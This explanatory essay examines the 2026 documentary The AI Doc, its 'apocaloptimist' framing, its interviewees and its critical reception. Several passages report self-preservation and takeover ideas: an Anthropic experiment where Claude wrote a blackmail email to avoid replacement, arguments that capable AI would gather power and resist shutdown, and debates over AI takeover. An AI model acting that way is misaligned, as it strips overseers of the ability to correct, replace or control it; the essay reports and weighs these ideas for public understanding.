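# How the documentary The AI Doc frames AI risk: the idea of the "apocaloptimist"

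## The film and what its makers mean by "apocaloptimist"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 104-minute American documentary about artificial intelligence (AI), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Utah on January 27, 2026, and Focus Features released it in US theaters on March 27. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and asks researchers, critics and company heads what sort of world his child will live in. He previously won an Academy Award for *Navalny* (2022), a documentary about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Tyrell is known for short documentaries with a handmade look, and he works in stop-motion animation. Both men come from Toronto, and their children were born a week apart, as they mention in POV's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*.

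The debate Roher enters has its own vocabulary. Existential risk is the risk that some event destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Much of the worry centers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible because they expect the benefits to outweigh the dangers. Some critics of AI focus instead on present harms, such as deepfake abuse, job losses and environmental damage from data centers. The AI race is the competition between companies and between countries that pushes each to build and release AI faster than it otherwise would.

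People define even basic terms such as AGI differently. In Creative Collaboration's *‘The AI Doc’ director* (2026), a repost of an interview by the technology site Mashable, the interviewer defined AGI as AI that could replace the average worker. Roher answered that AGI already exists by that definition. He defines it more strictly, as a system that outdoes an individual at anything, not just coding or writing an essay.

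### How the film came about

Daniel Kwan, one of the film's five producers, says it began the week after the March 2023 Academy Awards, where his film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won seven prizes. He says in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley", whom he does not name, got in touch, asked what he knew about AI and told him it was coming fast. He separately describes talking to Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticizing social media. He came away believing that people were building and releasing AI rapidly with no plan and "no adults in the room".

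Kwan and his producing partner Jonathan Wang turned to members of the *Navalny* team, whom they had met during the awards season. Newsday reports that the two groups thought they might finish in a year but needed almost three. Roher, who had only just made *Navalny*, did not want the job. In *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an account of the premiere for Sundance's own website, Silverstein (2026) quotes his first reply to the producers: "absolutely fucking not." Even after he started, he thought he had made "a grave mistake".

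The theme of fatherhood came from the directors, who were both expecting a first child. Kwan calls this discovery the team's first "aha" moment, because it gave a cold, technical subject a question that anyone could follow. Roher did the interviews on camera while Tyrell shaped the material behind the camera, but more people shared the work than the credits suggest. Roher described the makers to TheWrap as "a collective of filmmakers", with up to 12 people at a time acting as directors, producers and editors. They made the animated sequences without AI. Tyrell told POV that he wanted fingerprints on the puppets and small mistakes left in, to contrast with the digital subject.

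Before filming, the team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people, according to Silverstein, and Roher then interviewed more than 40 for the film. Ted Tremper, another producer, did much of this groundwork. Kwan says Tremper drew up a kind of map of what people in the industry believed and won their trust from the bottom to the top. Roher recalls in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that most of the company heads refused at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind eventually gave him interviews. Silverstein says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined, but Roher says Musk agreed and then vanished at the last minute.

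A reader who knows this history will reasonably expect a worried film, since people alarmed by the speed of AI prompted it. Harris and Raskin, who did much to shape Kwan's view, are also interviewed in it. Wang says she wanted a film that could "affect social change", and Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* takes its headline from Roher's account of his own motive. Silverstein, who is not hostile to the film, writes that it "never pretends neutrality is the goal".

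Nothing in Kwan's account suggests that the callers from Silicon Valley had any control over the film, and its producers had different concerns. Wang came to AI through its effect on environmental and social problems, Diane Becker fought for women and for more diverse voices, and Shane Boris feared that AI would strip wisdom out of human life. The cast also holds a wide range of views. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known people warning of human extinction, the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, and Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, who write chiefly about present harms. Still, a long guest list is weak evidence of balance, because only a minority of those 140 people appear in the film and the editing determined how much weight each of them got.

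### A word older than the film

"Apocaloptimist" combines "apocalypse" and "optimist". In the film, it describes someone who takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously and believes people can still affect the outcome. The directors did not invent the word, although De Facto Film Reviews calls it "a term coined in the film" and Netflix Junkie's *Daniel Roher’s “The AI Doc” Comes With a Warning* (2026) also suggests that they did.

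*Apocaloptimism*, a 2020 essay on climate change by the British writer Oliver Burkeman in New Philosopher, quotes an existing definition of an apocaloptimist as someone who "knows it's all going to shit" and still thinks "it will turn out OK". Culture of Peace's *Autobiographical Notes*, by a peace campaigner looking ahead to 2025, gives a very similar definition and describes it as the usual one. Buddhist Geeks' undated *Apocoloptimism*, which spells the word with an extra "o", credits a friend with introducing it "several years ago". The sociologist Dana R. Fisher used a similar term in an October 2024 TED talk, listed by American University, on how to be an "apocalyptic optimist" about the climate. These uses were about the climate, war or a general breakdown of the existing order, not AI.

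The two older definitions differ by one verb. Burkeman's apocaloptimist expects everything to go wrong but predicts that things *will* turn out OK, and Burkeman admits that the term is an oxymoron. In the Culture of Peace version, things *could* still turn out okay. *The AI Doc* takes the second view. Roher told Mashable that he had become "more and more concerned" since finishing the film, which would be odd if he were predicting a happy ending.

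### A forecast, an attitude and a commitment

Roher gave his fullest definition to Toronto Life. He said people tend to present AI as a technology that will either end the world or save it, and that an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary". He also called apocaloptimism "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". To Engadget he said, "It's a worldview", one that rejects both the end of the world and "unvarnished optimism". A joint statement by the two directors, which Netflix Junkie quotes without saying where they made it, emphasizes cooperation. It describes the apocaloptimist as someone who considers "all the promise and all the peril" and then "chooses to coordinate with others" to build a future worth having.

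Kwan offers another explanation of the title, without really defining "apocaloptimist". He says *The AI Doc* is the kind of generic name a committee would produce, and that the makers liked it because it was accessible. They added the peculiar subtitle to make the film feel special. For Kwan, the clash between the two halves reflects people's disagreement about the right way to deal with AI, whereas Roher describes mixed feelings within one person.

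These explanations mix three separate claims. The first is a forecast that AI could turn out terribly or wonderfully, and that nobody can yet rule out either. The second is an attitude, that a person should hold on to both fear and hope. The third is a commitment to act, in the belief that action can change the result. Roher's "binary" is mostly a forecast, his "discipline" is an attitude, and the directors' talk of coordinating with others is a commitment.

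A person can accept one of these and reject another. Suppose a river is rising toward a town and the levee may or may not hold. Ana accepts that forecast and feels only dread, but she fills sandbags all night anyway. Ben also accepts it and is equally frightened and hopeful, but he goes to bed because he thinks a few more sandbags will make no difference. Carla rejects the forecast because she is certain the levee will fail, and she spends the night driving her older neighbors to high ground.

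The distinction matters for the AI debate because the forecast contains no number. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent and someone who puts it at 2 percent both agree that either outcome is possible, and both may work as hard as anyone to prevent the bad one. Both could call themselves apocaloptimists, though they would disagree about nearly every practical question, starting with how much progress is worth giving up for safety. The word excludes people who are certain of the outcome and people who have given up, but it does little to distinguish among everyone else.

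Roher's reasons for refusing the binary also don't quite support the forecast. He told Toronto Life that some AI is "objectively awesome", that Anthropic's Claude helps him with research, and that other AI is destabilizing and ethically murky. These points are all about current AI, and a technology that is both useful and harmful today could still end in one of the two extremes years later. Many of the people who fear extinction would agree that current systems are useful; their argument is about more powerful successors. Roher's case is stronger when he describes what he heard from others. He told Mashable that intelligent, well-read people had told him opposite things, and that it was like "looking at two truths at the same time". Two opposite predictions cannot both come true, but AI can have the power to do both great good and great harm, and a layman faced with experts who disagree this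 sharply has good reason to be uncertain.

The attitude is the easiest part to defend, since it only requires people to consider the evidence on both sides. The cinematographer told Film Obsessive that even the interview lighting reflects "hope and concern existing at the same time". But people can hold this attitude and still do nothing, as Ben shows.

Burkeman and Roher give different reasons for an apocaloptimist's commitment to act. Burkeman's essay goes through the usual responses to the climate emergency (denial, despair, dread and hope) and finds them all tied too closely to what people would like to happen. Even hopeful people need to believe in a good outcome in order to act. Burkeman's apocaloptimist cleans up a polluted canal because it needs doing, without first asking whether it makes a difference to the planet. He also cites the masons who built York Minster over some 250 years,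 most of whom could not have expected to see it finished. Roher told Toronto Life that "we have agency," which implies that people can change the outcome if they push. His position therefore depends on action making a difference, while Burkeman's would still hold if it made none.

The De Facto Film Reviews reading is even further from the makers'. The reviewer takes apocaloptimism to mean that the collapse of "archaic modern systems" is both inevitable and necessary for a society with less hardship and more harmony. Someone who believed this would have a reason to let the collapse happen, while the makers treat catastrophe as something to prevent. No statement by Roher, Tyrell, Kwan or Wang quoted here supports the reading. Earlier uses of the word contain similar ideas, though the reviewer may not have known of them. The Culture of Peace campaigner adds a personal variant of the usual definition,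 in which something better can arrive only through "the self-destruction of the old", and Buddhist Geeks write of staying optimistic amid "the crumbling of old paradigms". The reviewer's interpretation is understandable because the word doesn't specify how "apocalypse" and "optimist" are connected.

### The case against cynicism

Roher argues for the commitment mainly by attacking cynicism. He told Mashable that five years earlier he would have said that AI was going to be terrible and that nobody could do anything about it. He now calls cynicism "very, very easy" and "the only wrong answer". He told Toronto Life that the worst thing people can do is declare themselves powerless against the big technology companies. He told Engadget that "collective action matters", and he offers some evidence that public pressure has already made a company retreat.

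There are two arguments against cynicism here, one practical and one moral. The practical argument is that cynicism fulfills itself, because if everyone assumes nothing can be done, nobody tries and nothing gets done. This holds if trying would have worked, which is what the cynic doubts. The moral argument comes from fatherhood. "It's irresponsible to be a parent and to be nihilistic or cynical," Roher told Mashable. That may well be true, but a duty to one's child is a reason to look for something useful to do, not evidence that it exists. Roher nearly concedes this when he says that he would once have found such talk corny, and that "there is no other choice".

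He also draws on family history. His grandfather was deported to Auschwitz at 14, was the only one of his family to survive, and went on to raise a family in Canada. The story is a strong argument for not giving up when the world looks finished, but it is less useful as a guide to existential risk, because only people whose world survived can tell such stories.

Tyrell says in the Netflix Junkie article that the directors' biggest realization was that there probably is no "off switch", since AI is already here and people cannot simply decide to reject it. Engadget, by contrast, summarizes Roher's position as the belief that people can still shape the future by criticizing AI "or outright rejecting it". These positions are compatible only if Roher means rejecting particular uses of AI, which does seem to be his view. He told Mashable that AI "isn't going anywhere", and in the same interview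 imagined people refusing some uses of it, such as a video game made by AI. But whether the world should stop building more powerful systems altogether is a disputed political question, and the makers treat it as more or less settled, even though the fact that AI already exists does not show that its development has to continue.

When the team began work, Wang recalls, people kept asking whether AI was good or bad, a question he considers "fundamentally flawed" because the answer is both. He thinks the problem to act on is the "no-holds-barred race to get it out as fast as possible". That race consists of decisions by companies and governments, which laws, agreements or public anger can change. Kwan says one interviewee warned that the film would be out of date by the time it came out, so the team chose to look at the economic, political and ideological pressures behind AI, which change more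 slowly than what the systems can do.

However, shifting the focus from the technology to the race between companies does not make the film neutral. An accelerationist can agree that companies are racing and see nothing wrong with it, since a faster race brings the benefits sooner. Someone who believes that nobody knows how to control a very capable AI will answer that a slow, careful company could also build a fatal one. Saying that AI will bring both good and bad also leaves open how much of each to expect.

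Wang sounds warier than the word "optimist" suggests. He is delighted that AI may help decode animal communication, but points out that the same tool could help people catch and kill animals more efficiently. Kwan thinks AI currently makes most sense in narrow uses, such as the software that Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, used to look for points of agreement among citizens. These two producers, at least, are optimistic less about AI than about what people might do about it.

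## From expecting a child to a call for action: what the film shows

Roher begins by asking each guest what AI is, and the experts struggle to answer. The Oprah Podcast's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job* includes clips in which they hesitate and call it a good question. When one guest describes superintelligence as a single system more competent than all of humanity, Roher interrupts to say it sounds like "sci-fi bullshit".

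He eventually learns that intelligence is largely a matter of recognizing patterns, and that developers grow systems like ChatGPT rather than program them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, explains the second point in its guide for viewers, MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026). Developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the output looks right. Because nobody writes the individual behaviors, developers can't trace a bad one to a line of code. The film depicts AI as hundreds of wooden cubes that turn into other objects in stop-motion, according to SLUG Magazine's *My Worries Remain After Watching The AI Doc* (2026). The cubes suit a technology with no fixed shape, but they explain little about how neural networks work.

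### The warnings

The first long run of interviews is about catastrophe. *Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the fullest account of it. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, presents instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A capable system told to reduce a city's traffic jams will do better if it controls more traffic lights, has more computing power and has a bigger budget, and it will fail if someone switches it off. The same is true if the goal is to cure a disease or sell shoes. A system that plans well enough would therefore tend to gather power and resist shutdown, even though nobody asked it to do either.

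Ladish thinks a far more capable AI could harm people without hating them, just as people who build a highway through an anthill have nothing against the ants.

The anthill illustrates indifference but doesn't prove that an AI would be indifferent. It would be the wrong picture if engineers managed to build a system that cared about people. The earlier point about growing AI matters here because MIRI argues that training shapes only outward behavior, and that different inner drives could produce the same good behavior until circumstances change. Viewers have to connect these points largely by themselves. Thezvi cannot remember anyone in the film using the word "alignment", the field's name for the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

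The film also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave its model Claude access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that engineers planned to replace the model and that the lead engineer was having an affair. Claude wrote a blackmail email. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and Ladish answers that "it learned to do that on its own". Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* objects that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail to avoid replacement, but not how often one would do so outside a scenario designed to encourage it.

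Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, argues more simply that making things smarter and more capable than ourselves is not safe and that this needs no further justification, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the builders. Yudkowsky says that people should not like their chances if they share a planet with much smarter beings who want other things and don't care about them. When Roher asks him about the collapse of humanity, he replies that he expects "the abrupt extermination". Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* (2026) singles out this exchange. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk adviser, also supports the case that such AI is dangerous.

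Leahy's argument is the hardest to dismiss, but it commits him to the least because, like the word "apocaloptimist", it contains no number. Yudkowsky comes closer to a forecast by assuming that the smarter beings won't care.

Several reviewers repeat a remark by Tristan Harris, who says he has friends working on AI risk who don't expect their children to see high school. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) opens with it. The remark is alarming, but it is a second-hand report of what some people believe, and people who choose to work on AI risk were probably more worried than other researchers to begin with.

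### Panic in a sketchbook

Roher takes all this badly. He searches the internet for ways to survive off the grid, a sequence the education writer fitzyhistory found amusing (*The AI:Doc Should Be Required Viewing in Schools*). An animation shows his fear as an "anxiety mountain". About halfway through the film, when his parents ask him to describe his project, he tells them, "We're making a movie about the end of the world." Screen Daily's article *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) opens with that scene.

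He also has a panic attack with his parents, which Tyrell conveys by racing through Roher's drawings. At that speed, they look like thoughts he can't stop. Tyrell told POV that this was "a great way to illustrate an existential crisis". The technique works because the drawings are part of Roher's ordinary life. Ferreira (2026) points out in *The AI Doc* that he sketches constantly on camera. Painted pages from his sketchbooks also serve as title cards, and elsewhere in the film the pages help him put his thoughts in order.

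The directors use the same notebook style for a conversation between Roher and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy. In a flip-page cartoon, Lindy, pregnant with their first child, begs him to become more hopeful. She also narrates much of the film, and Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* credits her with correcting him both when he gets too gloomy and when he gets carried away. The drawings make it easy to share Roher's fear but don't show whether that much fear is justified.

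### The search for hope

Lindy's worry about her husband prompts the film's turn toward optimism. Roher asks whether there is a way to be optimistic about AI. Thezvi admires his openness and describes this part of the film as an attempt to stop panicking "regardless of the underlying truth".

Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, tells him that people are entering "a glorious period of human transformation". He promises patient tutors for every child, better health care, longer lives, cheaper food and an end to pandemics. The accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, also known online as Beff Jezos, expects a world without poverty, disease or global warming. On this view, people always fear new technology, and the fear is natural and can even be useful.

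They argue from experience that earlier technologies frightened people and then made life better, so AI, as another technology, will probably do the same. Thezvi allows that this record should make anyone a little more doubtful of the next prediction of doom. It is most persuasive about familiar troubles, such as workers having to change trades. But it doesn't answer Ladish or Yudkowsky, who argue that AI may differ from earlier tools by pursuing goals of its own, because a good record with tractors and vaccines is little evidence about that. Harris and others among the worried readily agree that the benefits are real, but deny that these make the danger any smaller.

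One guest says the question is whether humanity can survive *without* AGI, and mentions an asteroid strike. This at least compares the risk of building AGI with the risk of not building it. But asteroids big enough to threaten civilization hit Earth so rarely that waiting a few decades for safer AI would add almost nothing to that danger. The guest would need a much more urgent threat to justify hurrying.

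Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, also appears among the optimists. She does not dismiss existential risk, but she talks mostly about the benefits and asks what we humans want the technology to do for us. MIRI replies that she is assuming a system far more capable than people would still do what they want. Her question makes sense for current AI, which is used as a tool. MIRI's objection applies only if later systems stop being tools, and the two camps disagree about whether they will.

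Roher has a personal reason to want the optimists to be right. In one scene, he mentions his father's cancer treatment and his hope that AI might help, and Harris is visibly moved.

### Present harms and the race

Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and others then return the discussion to present harms, including inequality. The reviewer fitzyhistory counts only one quote from Bender. The film also includes parents whose children died by suicide after exchanges with AI, and an example of political manipulation from a Czech election campaign. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that democracy is "simply impossible" once people lose all trust.

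These harms are easier to establish than extinction because they don't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, but each still has to be checked. For example, the journalist Karen Hao says that people are at risk of running out of drinking water. Techdirt responds that data centers in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. One county's figures can't rule out shortages elsewhere, but they make the general warning look too sweeping.

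The film then turns to the AI race. Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc* describes five big companies competing for a lucrative first place. Leahy calls several simultaneous attempts at AGI the worst possible situation. The company heads say they feel trapped, because any company that paused alone would fall behind. This helps explain why people who openly fear the technology keep building it.

Some guests go further and say the lab that does the least safety work wins. Thezvi thinks this is one of the film's weaker arguments, because it holds only if safety work makes a product less useful and the competitors are nearly level. A company with a long lead could take some precautions and stay ahead, and customers may prefer a system that behaves reliably.

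Harris's answer to the race is a narrow path between two extremes, which the film calls "let it rip" and "lock it up", according to Common Sense Media. The film rejects letting it rip, or unrestrained development, mainly because of the risk of misuse, since an AI that could cure cancer could also make bioweapons. Thezvi agrees that this approach would end in disaster but thinks the film leaves out a step: if everyone had very advanced AI, people would have to hand their decisions to it to keep up with one another, and the AI systems would in effect be in charge.

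In thezvi's account, the opposite extreme is to shut down AI development. The film gives two reasons against this. People would lose the benefits indefinitely, and a shutdown would work only if everyone took part, including China. Hassabis and others make the second point.

Neither reason is decisive. A halt need not be permanent, and Leahy has elsewhere proposed one of 20 years, in a plan also called "Narrow Path". Getting everyone to take part is difficult, but Harris's own path has the same problem, because slowing a race also requires rivals to cooperate. Rivals might accept limits more readily than a ban, but a ban could be simpler to check. MIRI, which wants a ban, suggests that inspectors could track the specialized hardware that advanced AI needs.

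### What the company heads say

Roher takes these worries to the people leading the AI race. Altman tells him OpenAI will build a new model, test it carefully, release it gradually, find out whether it is safe and only then take the next step. He admits this is less "flashy" than a brilliant scientist finding a way to make AI perfectly safe. He also says OpenAI can use its lead over competitors to be careful. Asked whether the company has a plan for a model that goes rogue and does great damage, he says yes but doesn't describe the plan.

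Dario Amodei says companies need government help with coordination and safety. Hassabis adds that the coordination would have to be international. When Roher says he can't expect one of the company leaders to promise that everything will go well, the reply is "That is impossible."

Altman's method is how engineers improve many products, and it works well when the early failures are small enough to fix. MIRI objects that good behavior in today's tests can't establish how a far more capable system would behave in a new situation, where the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it. A lead improves safety only if the company is willing to use it to slow down. Amodei and Hassabis support Harris's case better than Altman does, since both describe a problem that no company can solve alone.

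Musk and Zuckerberg, the other two company heads Roher wanted, do not appear. Zuckerberg never returned the call, according to ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc*.

### Would you have a child now?

Throughout these interviews, Roher asks people whether they would have a child today, given the state of AI. Many of those worried about AI say no. Yudkowsky says he won't have one in this timeline, and others would rather deal with AI first. Thezvi got the impression that they don't try to dissuade anyone else, but Screen Daily reports that Harris tells Roher that having a child right now might be ill-advised.

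The optimists take the opposite view. Diamandis says there has never been a better time, and Silverstein quotes a guest who calls this "the best possible time in human history to have a child".

According to TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026), the company heads also say yes, absolutely, to having a child, because everything is going to be great. This summary fits Altman better than Dario Amodei. Altman sounds untroubled, telling Roher, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." But Amodei, according to Nonfics' *The AI Doc*, says nobody knows where things are going, so people should do what they were going to do anyway.

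The question turns an abstract probability into a decision. Tyrell told the host of Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative* that talk of a drastically changed future "was suddenly a different thing" once he was expecting a child. People can cite a 10 percent risk without changing what they do, but someone deciding whether to start a family has to work out whether 10 percent is enough to matter. MIRI quotes Amodei, outside the film, putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Judging by his answer, he doesn't think a risk of that size should decide the question.

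However, a willingness to have children is not evidence about how AI will turn out. People decide for many reasons besides AI, such as money, age and how much they want a family. They also disagree about what a short life would be worth. Thezvi takes the danger of extinction very seriously but still sides with the optimists here, arguing that children are better off with whatever time they get than with none. At most, the answers suggest how sincerely people hold their views. Yudkowsky's refusal makes it more likely that he means what he says about extinction, but he could still be wrong.

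Vincent (2026) complains that Roher, in *The AI Doc*, finds Altman comforting partly because Altman is also about to become a father. In one clip, Roher says he started the film because Lindy was six months pregnant, but according to Common Sense Media's summary, he learned of the pregnancy only after the first bleak interviews. In both versions, the baby is on the way while he is still asking questions, so he wants reassurance from his guests rather than help deciding whether to have a child.

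### The false ending

Toward the end, Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, gives Roher the word "apocaloptimist". Reed (2026), in *SXSW Review*, credits Matheny with coining it, but the word is older than the film.

The film then seems to end with a montage of babies. Ferreira takes it as a reminder that people have come through great changes before. As an argument, this has the same weakness as the optimists' appeal to past technology. But the film continues, and Vincent counts several false endings and credits Lindy's questions with leading to a stronger ending. DiCristino (2026), in *The AI Doc*, is less impressed, and notes that just seconds before the closing message arrives, Lindy points out how hopeful it will be.

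In the real ending, Harris calls on viewers to act, and a QR code directs them to a website. The film urges them to contact their representatives and press for international cooperation. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026) mentions that Roher's child is born healthy by the end.

The directors don't estimate the chance of disaster, and they reject both developing AI at full speed and stopping it entirely. Thezvi observes that the subtitle is about how Roher *became* an apocaloptimist, not whether apocaloptimists are right. Roher starts by asking whether to bring a child into this world, which a couple can decide by themselves without affecting AI. He ends by asking what people are going to do about the AI race, which he can't answer without the audience.

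## Whether the film's balance is fair: critics and people in the AI debate

Most critics liked *The AI Doc*. On Rotten Tomatoes, which classes each review as positive or negative, 89% of 53 reviews were positive in June 2026. By October the figure was 86% of 57, which Apple TV breaks down into 49 positive reviews and 8 negative ones. The film had a lower score, 65, in April on Metacritic, which gives each review a mark out of 100 and takes a weighted average. That score was based on only ten reviews: five positive, four mixed and one negative.

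Much of the gap probably comes from how the scores are calculated. Rotten Tomatoes counts a mild recommendation the same as a rave, so 57 lukewarm recommendations would produce a score of 100%. Ten reviews is also a very small sample. The Playlist gave the film 100, and if all ten reviews counted equally, dropping that one would lower the average to about 61.

Neither number shows whether the film treats the AI debate fairly. Film critics can judge whether a documentary is worth watching, but few can check what the guests say about AI. The summary on Rotten Tomatoes calls the film "a balanced inquiry". The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) praises it for covering the whole debate "without oversimplifying it". People can also like the film without sharing its outlook. Reed, for example, appreciates the directors' work but thinks he may be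 "the furthest thing from" an apocaloptimist. The harshest criticism comes largely from people who follow AI closely, including two who appear in the film.

### The charge of false balance

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, makes a detailed case against the film in Techdirt. She accuses it of false balance, or presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence for them is unequal. As an example, she says the film pairs Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

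This comparison is selective, matching a strong résumé on one side with a weak one on the other. The cast also includes Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and takes the danger of extinction seriously. The charge of false balance is strongest where a large body of evidence points one way, as it does on vaccines. Nobody has such evidence about systems more capable than people. Weiss-Blatt quotes the writer David William Silva, who says that predicting extinction is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Leahy puts the burden of proof on the people building the systems. The two sides disagree about who has to prove what, and including only one of them in the film would have meant taking that side's answer for granted.

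Weiss-Blatt is more convincing about what the film leaves out. Harris appears to stand between the two camps, and the film gradually adopts his proposal. But his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She also cites a podcast in which the producers told Harris that he had approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that his presentation *The AI Dilemma* led them to make a film about AI. The center also has a stake in the film's success. Its *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) promotes the documentary, which features three of the center's co-founders. None of this makes Harris wrong, but viewers who knew it would probably weigh his middle position differently.

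Weiss-Blatt also wants the film to mention its guests' more drastic views. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and Leahy has said he doubts that humanity will survive the century. It is fair to tell an audience this before it hears their advice. Her example about Harris fails, though. In 2023 he said he would not have accepted an AI cure for his mother's cancer if the world went extinct a year later. Weiss-Blatt contrasts this with the scene in which he is moved by Roher's hopes for his father, but someone can badly want a cure and still refuse it if it would lead to extinction.

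She alleges three falsehoods, some more convincingly than others. Her complaint about the blackmail experiment is good because Ladish's answer leaves out how hard the researchers pushed the model.

Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI is harder to judge. Weiss-Blatt replies that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and employment law already apply to AI, and she quotes the Federal Trade Commission in support. As a count of laws, the claim is hard to defend. But most of the laws she lists also apply to sandwich shops, and they deal mainly with harm to customers, workers and competitors. Her list contains no rule that a company must get permission before it trains a powerful model, which is the gap Leahy worries about.

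On drinking water, she adds that Karen Hao had to correct a figure in her book *Empire of AI* that was off by a factor of 4,500. The correction gave the filmmakers a reason to check what Hao told them, though the error in the book does not make her separate statement in the film false, and she did say "potentially".

The best reply to the charge of careless fact-checking comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). He noticed guests spinning or making poor arguments, and he was glad that Roher did not tell viewers which ones they were. That approach suits someone who writes about AI for a living, but it is less useful to the film's intended audience, most of whom can't tell which guests are doing this. On-screen text could have corrected a factual error without taking sides on whether AI will cause human extinction.

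### Fear as advertising

In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, a review for the technology site The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) complains that the film has plenty of access but too little thought. Both the worried guests and the optimists describe extreme futures with little challenge from the film, so the first half resembles "an overlong advertisement for the technology". On this view, even the warnings are advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful. Alix Dunn, host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, calls doom and salvation "two sides of the same Bitcoin", a phrase borrowed from the scholar Ruha Benjamin.

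The Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects the claim that warnings about AI are advertising. It wants an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI, and a company would gain little from calling for a ban on its own next product. A warning could still impress investors and customers, and so help the industry even if the speaker doesn't want it to. Pulliam-Moore says AI firms have used such fears to sell their products but offers no evidence of how well this works. Even if fear does sell AI, that doesn't make it unfounded.

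Events since the release also make it harder to treat every warning as a sales pitch. Democracy Now! reported in October 2026 that AI-driven hacks and other incidents had further alarmed people who study AI. These incidents support the claim that AI can do serious damage, though they are far less severe than extinction.

Pulliam-Moore's criticisms of particular choices are more convincing. When one guest talks about a robot uprising, the directors cut to clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Thezvi, who admires the film, would also have put less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction. The clips undermine the argument they are supposed to illustrate, since Ladish's anthill analogy is about a system that doesn't care about people, while the machines in those movies are at war with them. Pulliam-Moore also points out that Roher, who draws throughout the film, never asks what AI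 is doing to artists and filmmakers. This is a strange gap in a documentary that emphasizes its handmade animation.

Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* likewise finds the film more anxious than rigorous and says it offers little new insight. The reviewer recommends Hao's *Empire of AI* for that instead, a book whose water figures Weiss-Blatt faults.

### The arguments the optimists didn't make

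Thezvi says the hopeful guests have excellent "vibes" but almost no argument beyond the record of past technology. The writer Aella reportedly came out of the film angry with them for making no arguments. Thezvi isn't angry, because he thinks the film helps viewers by showing the optimists' case in a form the optimists accept as fair. He concludes that the "nothing to worry about" side has no good arguments.

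That conclusion goes further than a film can support, because the producers chose the optimists and the editors chose which minutes of each interview to keep. According to thezvi, the economist Robin Hanson said that better arguments against a high risk exist, but nobody in the film made them. Thezvi accepts that there are good arguments for putting humanity's chances higher than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does.

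Hanson has made some of these arguments himself. He disputes the scenario in which a single project's AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable and takes over before anyone can react. He says this would require one very large jump in progress that improved abilities across the board and that the project kept secret for a long time. Each of these is rare in the history of technology, and all three together are much rarer. If each occurred independently with one technology in ten, only one in a thousand would have all three. Hanson also doubts that capable AI naturally turns into an agent with goals, or that its values would change radically as it grew. He thinks owners who test and monitor a profitable system would probably notice such a change.

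This is a serious argument, and including it would have improved the film. Its weak point is the word "independently". An AI that was good at improving AI might make a large jump in many abilities at once, and multiplying the three probabilities would then give far too low an answer. The doubt about agents also looks much weaker now, because AI companies deliberately build and sell them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* attacks the reliance on history altogether. It argues that fairly simple designs could plan their way to almost any outcome, that the path from today's AI to such a design need not be long, and that people can learn things about an unprecedented future from computer science that they can't learn from past trends. But such a design could exist without anyone finding it soon, and Hanson's historical record is at least some evidence about how inventions usually arrive.

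*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues more generally that forecasts are reasonable up to about five years ahead and nearly useless for policy after that, and that any estimate of extinction risk should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. The warning about long forecasts is sensible, although it also undermines Diamandis's promises of longer lives and an end to pandemics. Starting from zero is a mistake because, under the ordinary rules of probability, an estimate that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever the evidence. A very low starting point would be defensible for natural disasters, which people have survived for some 3,000 centuries, but none of those centuries had advanced AI.

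### Interviewees who rejected the film

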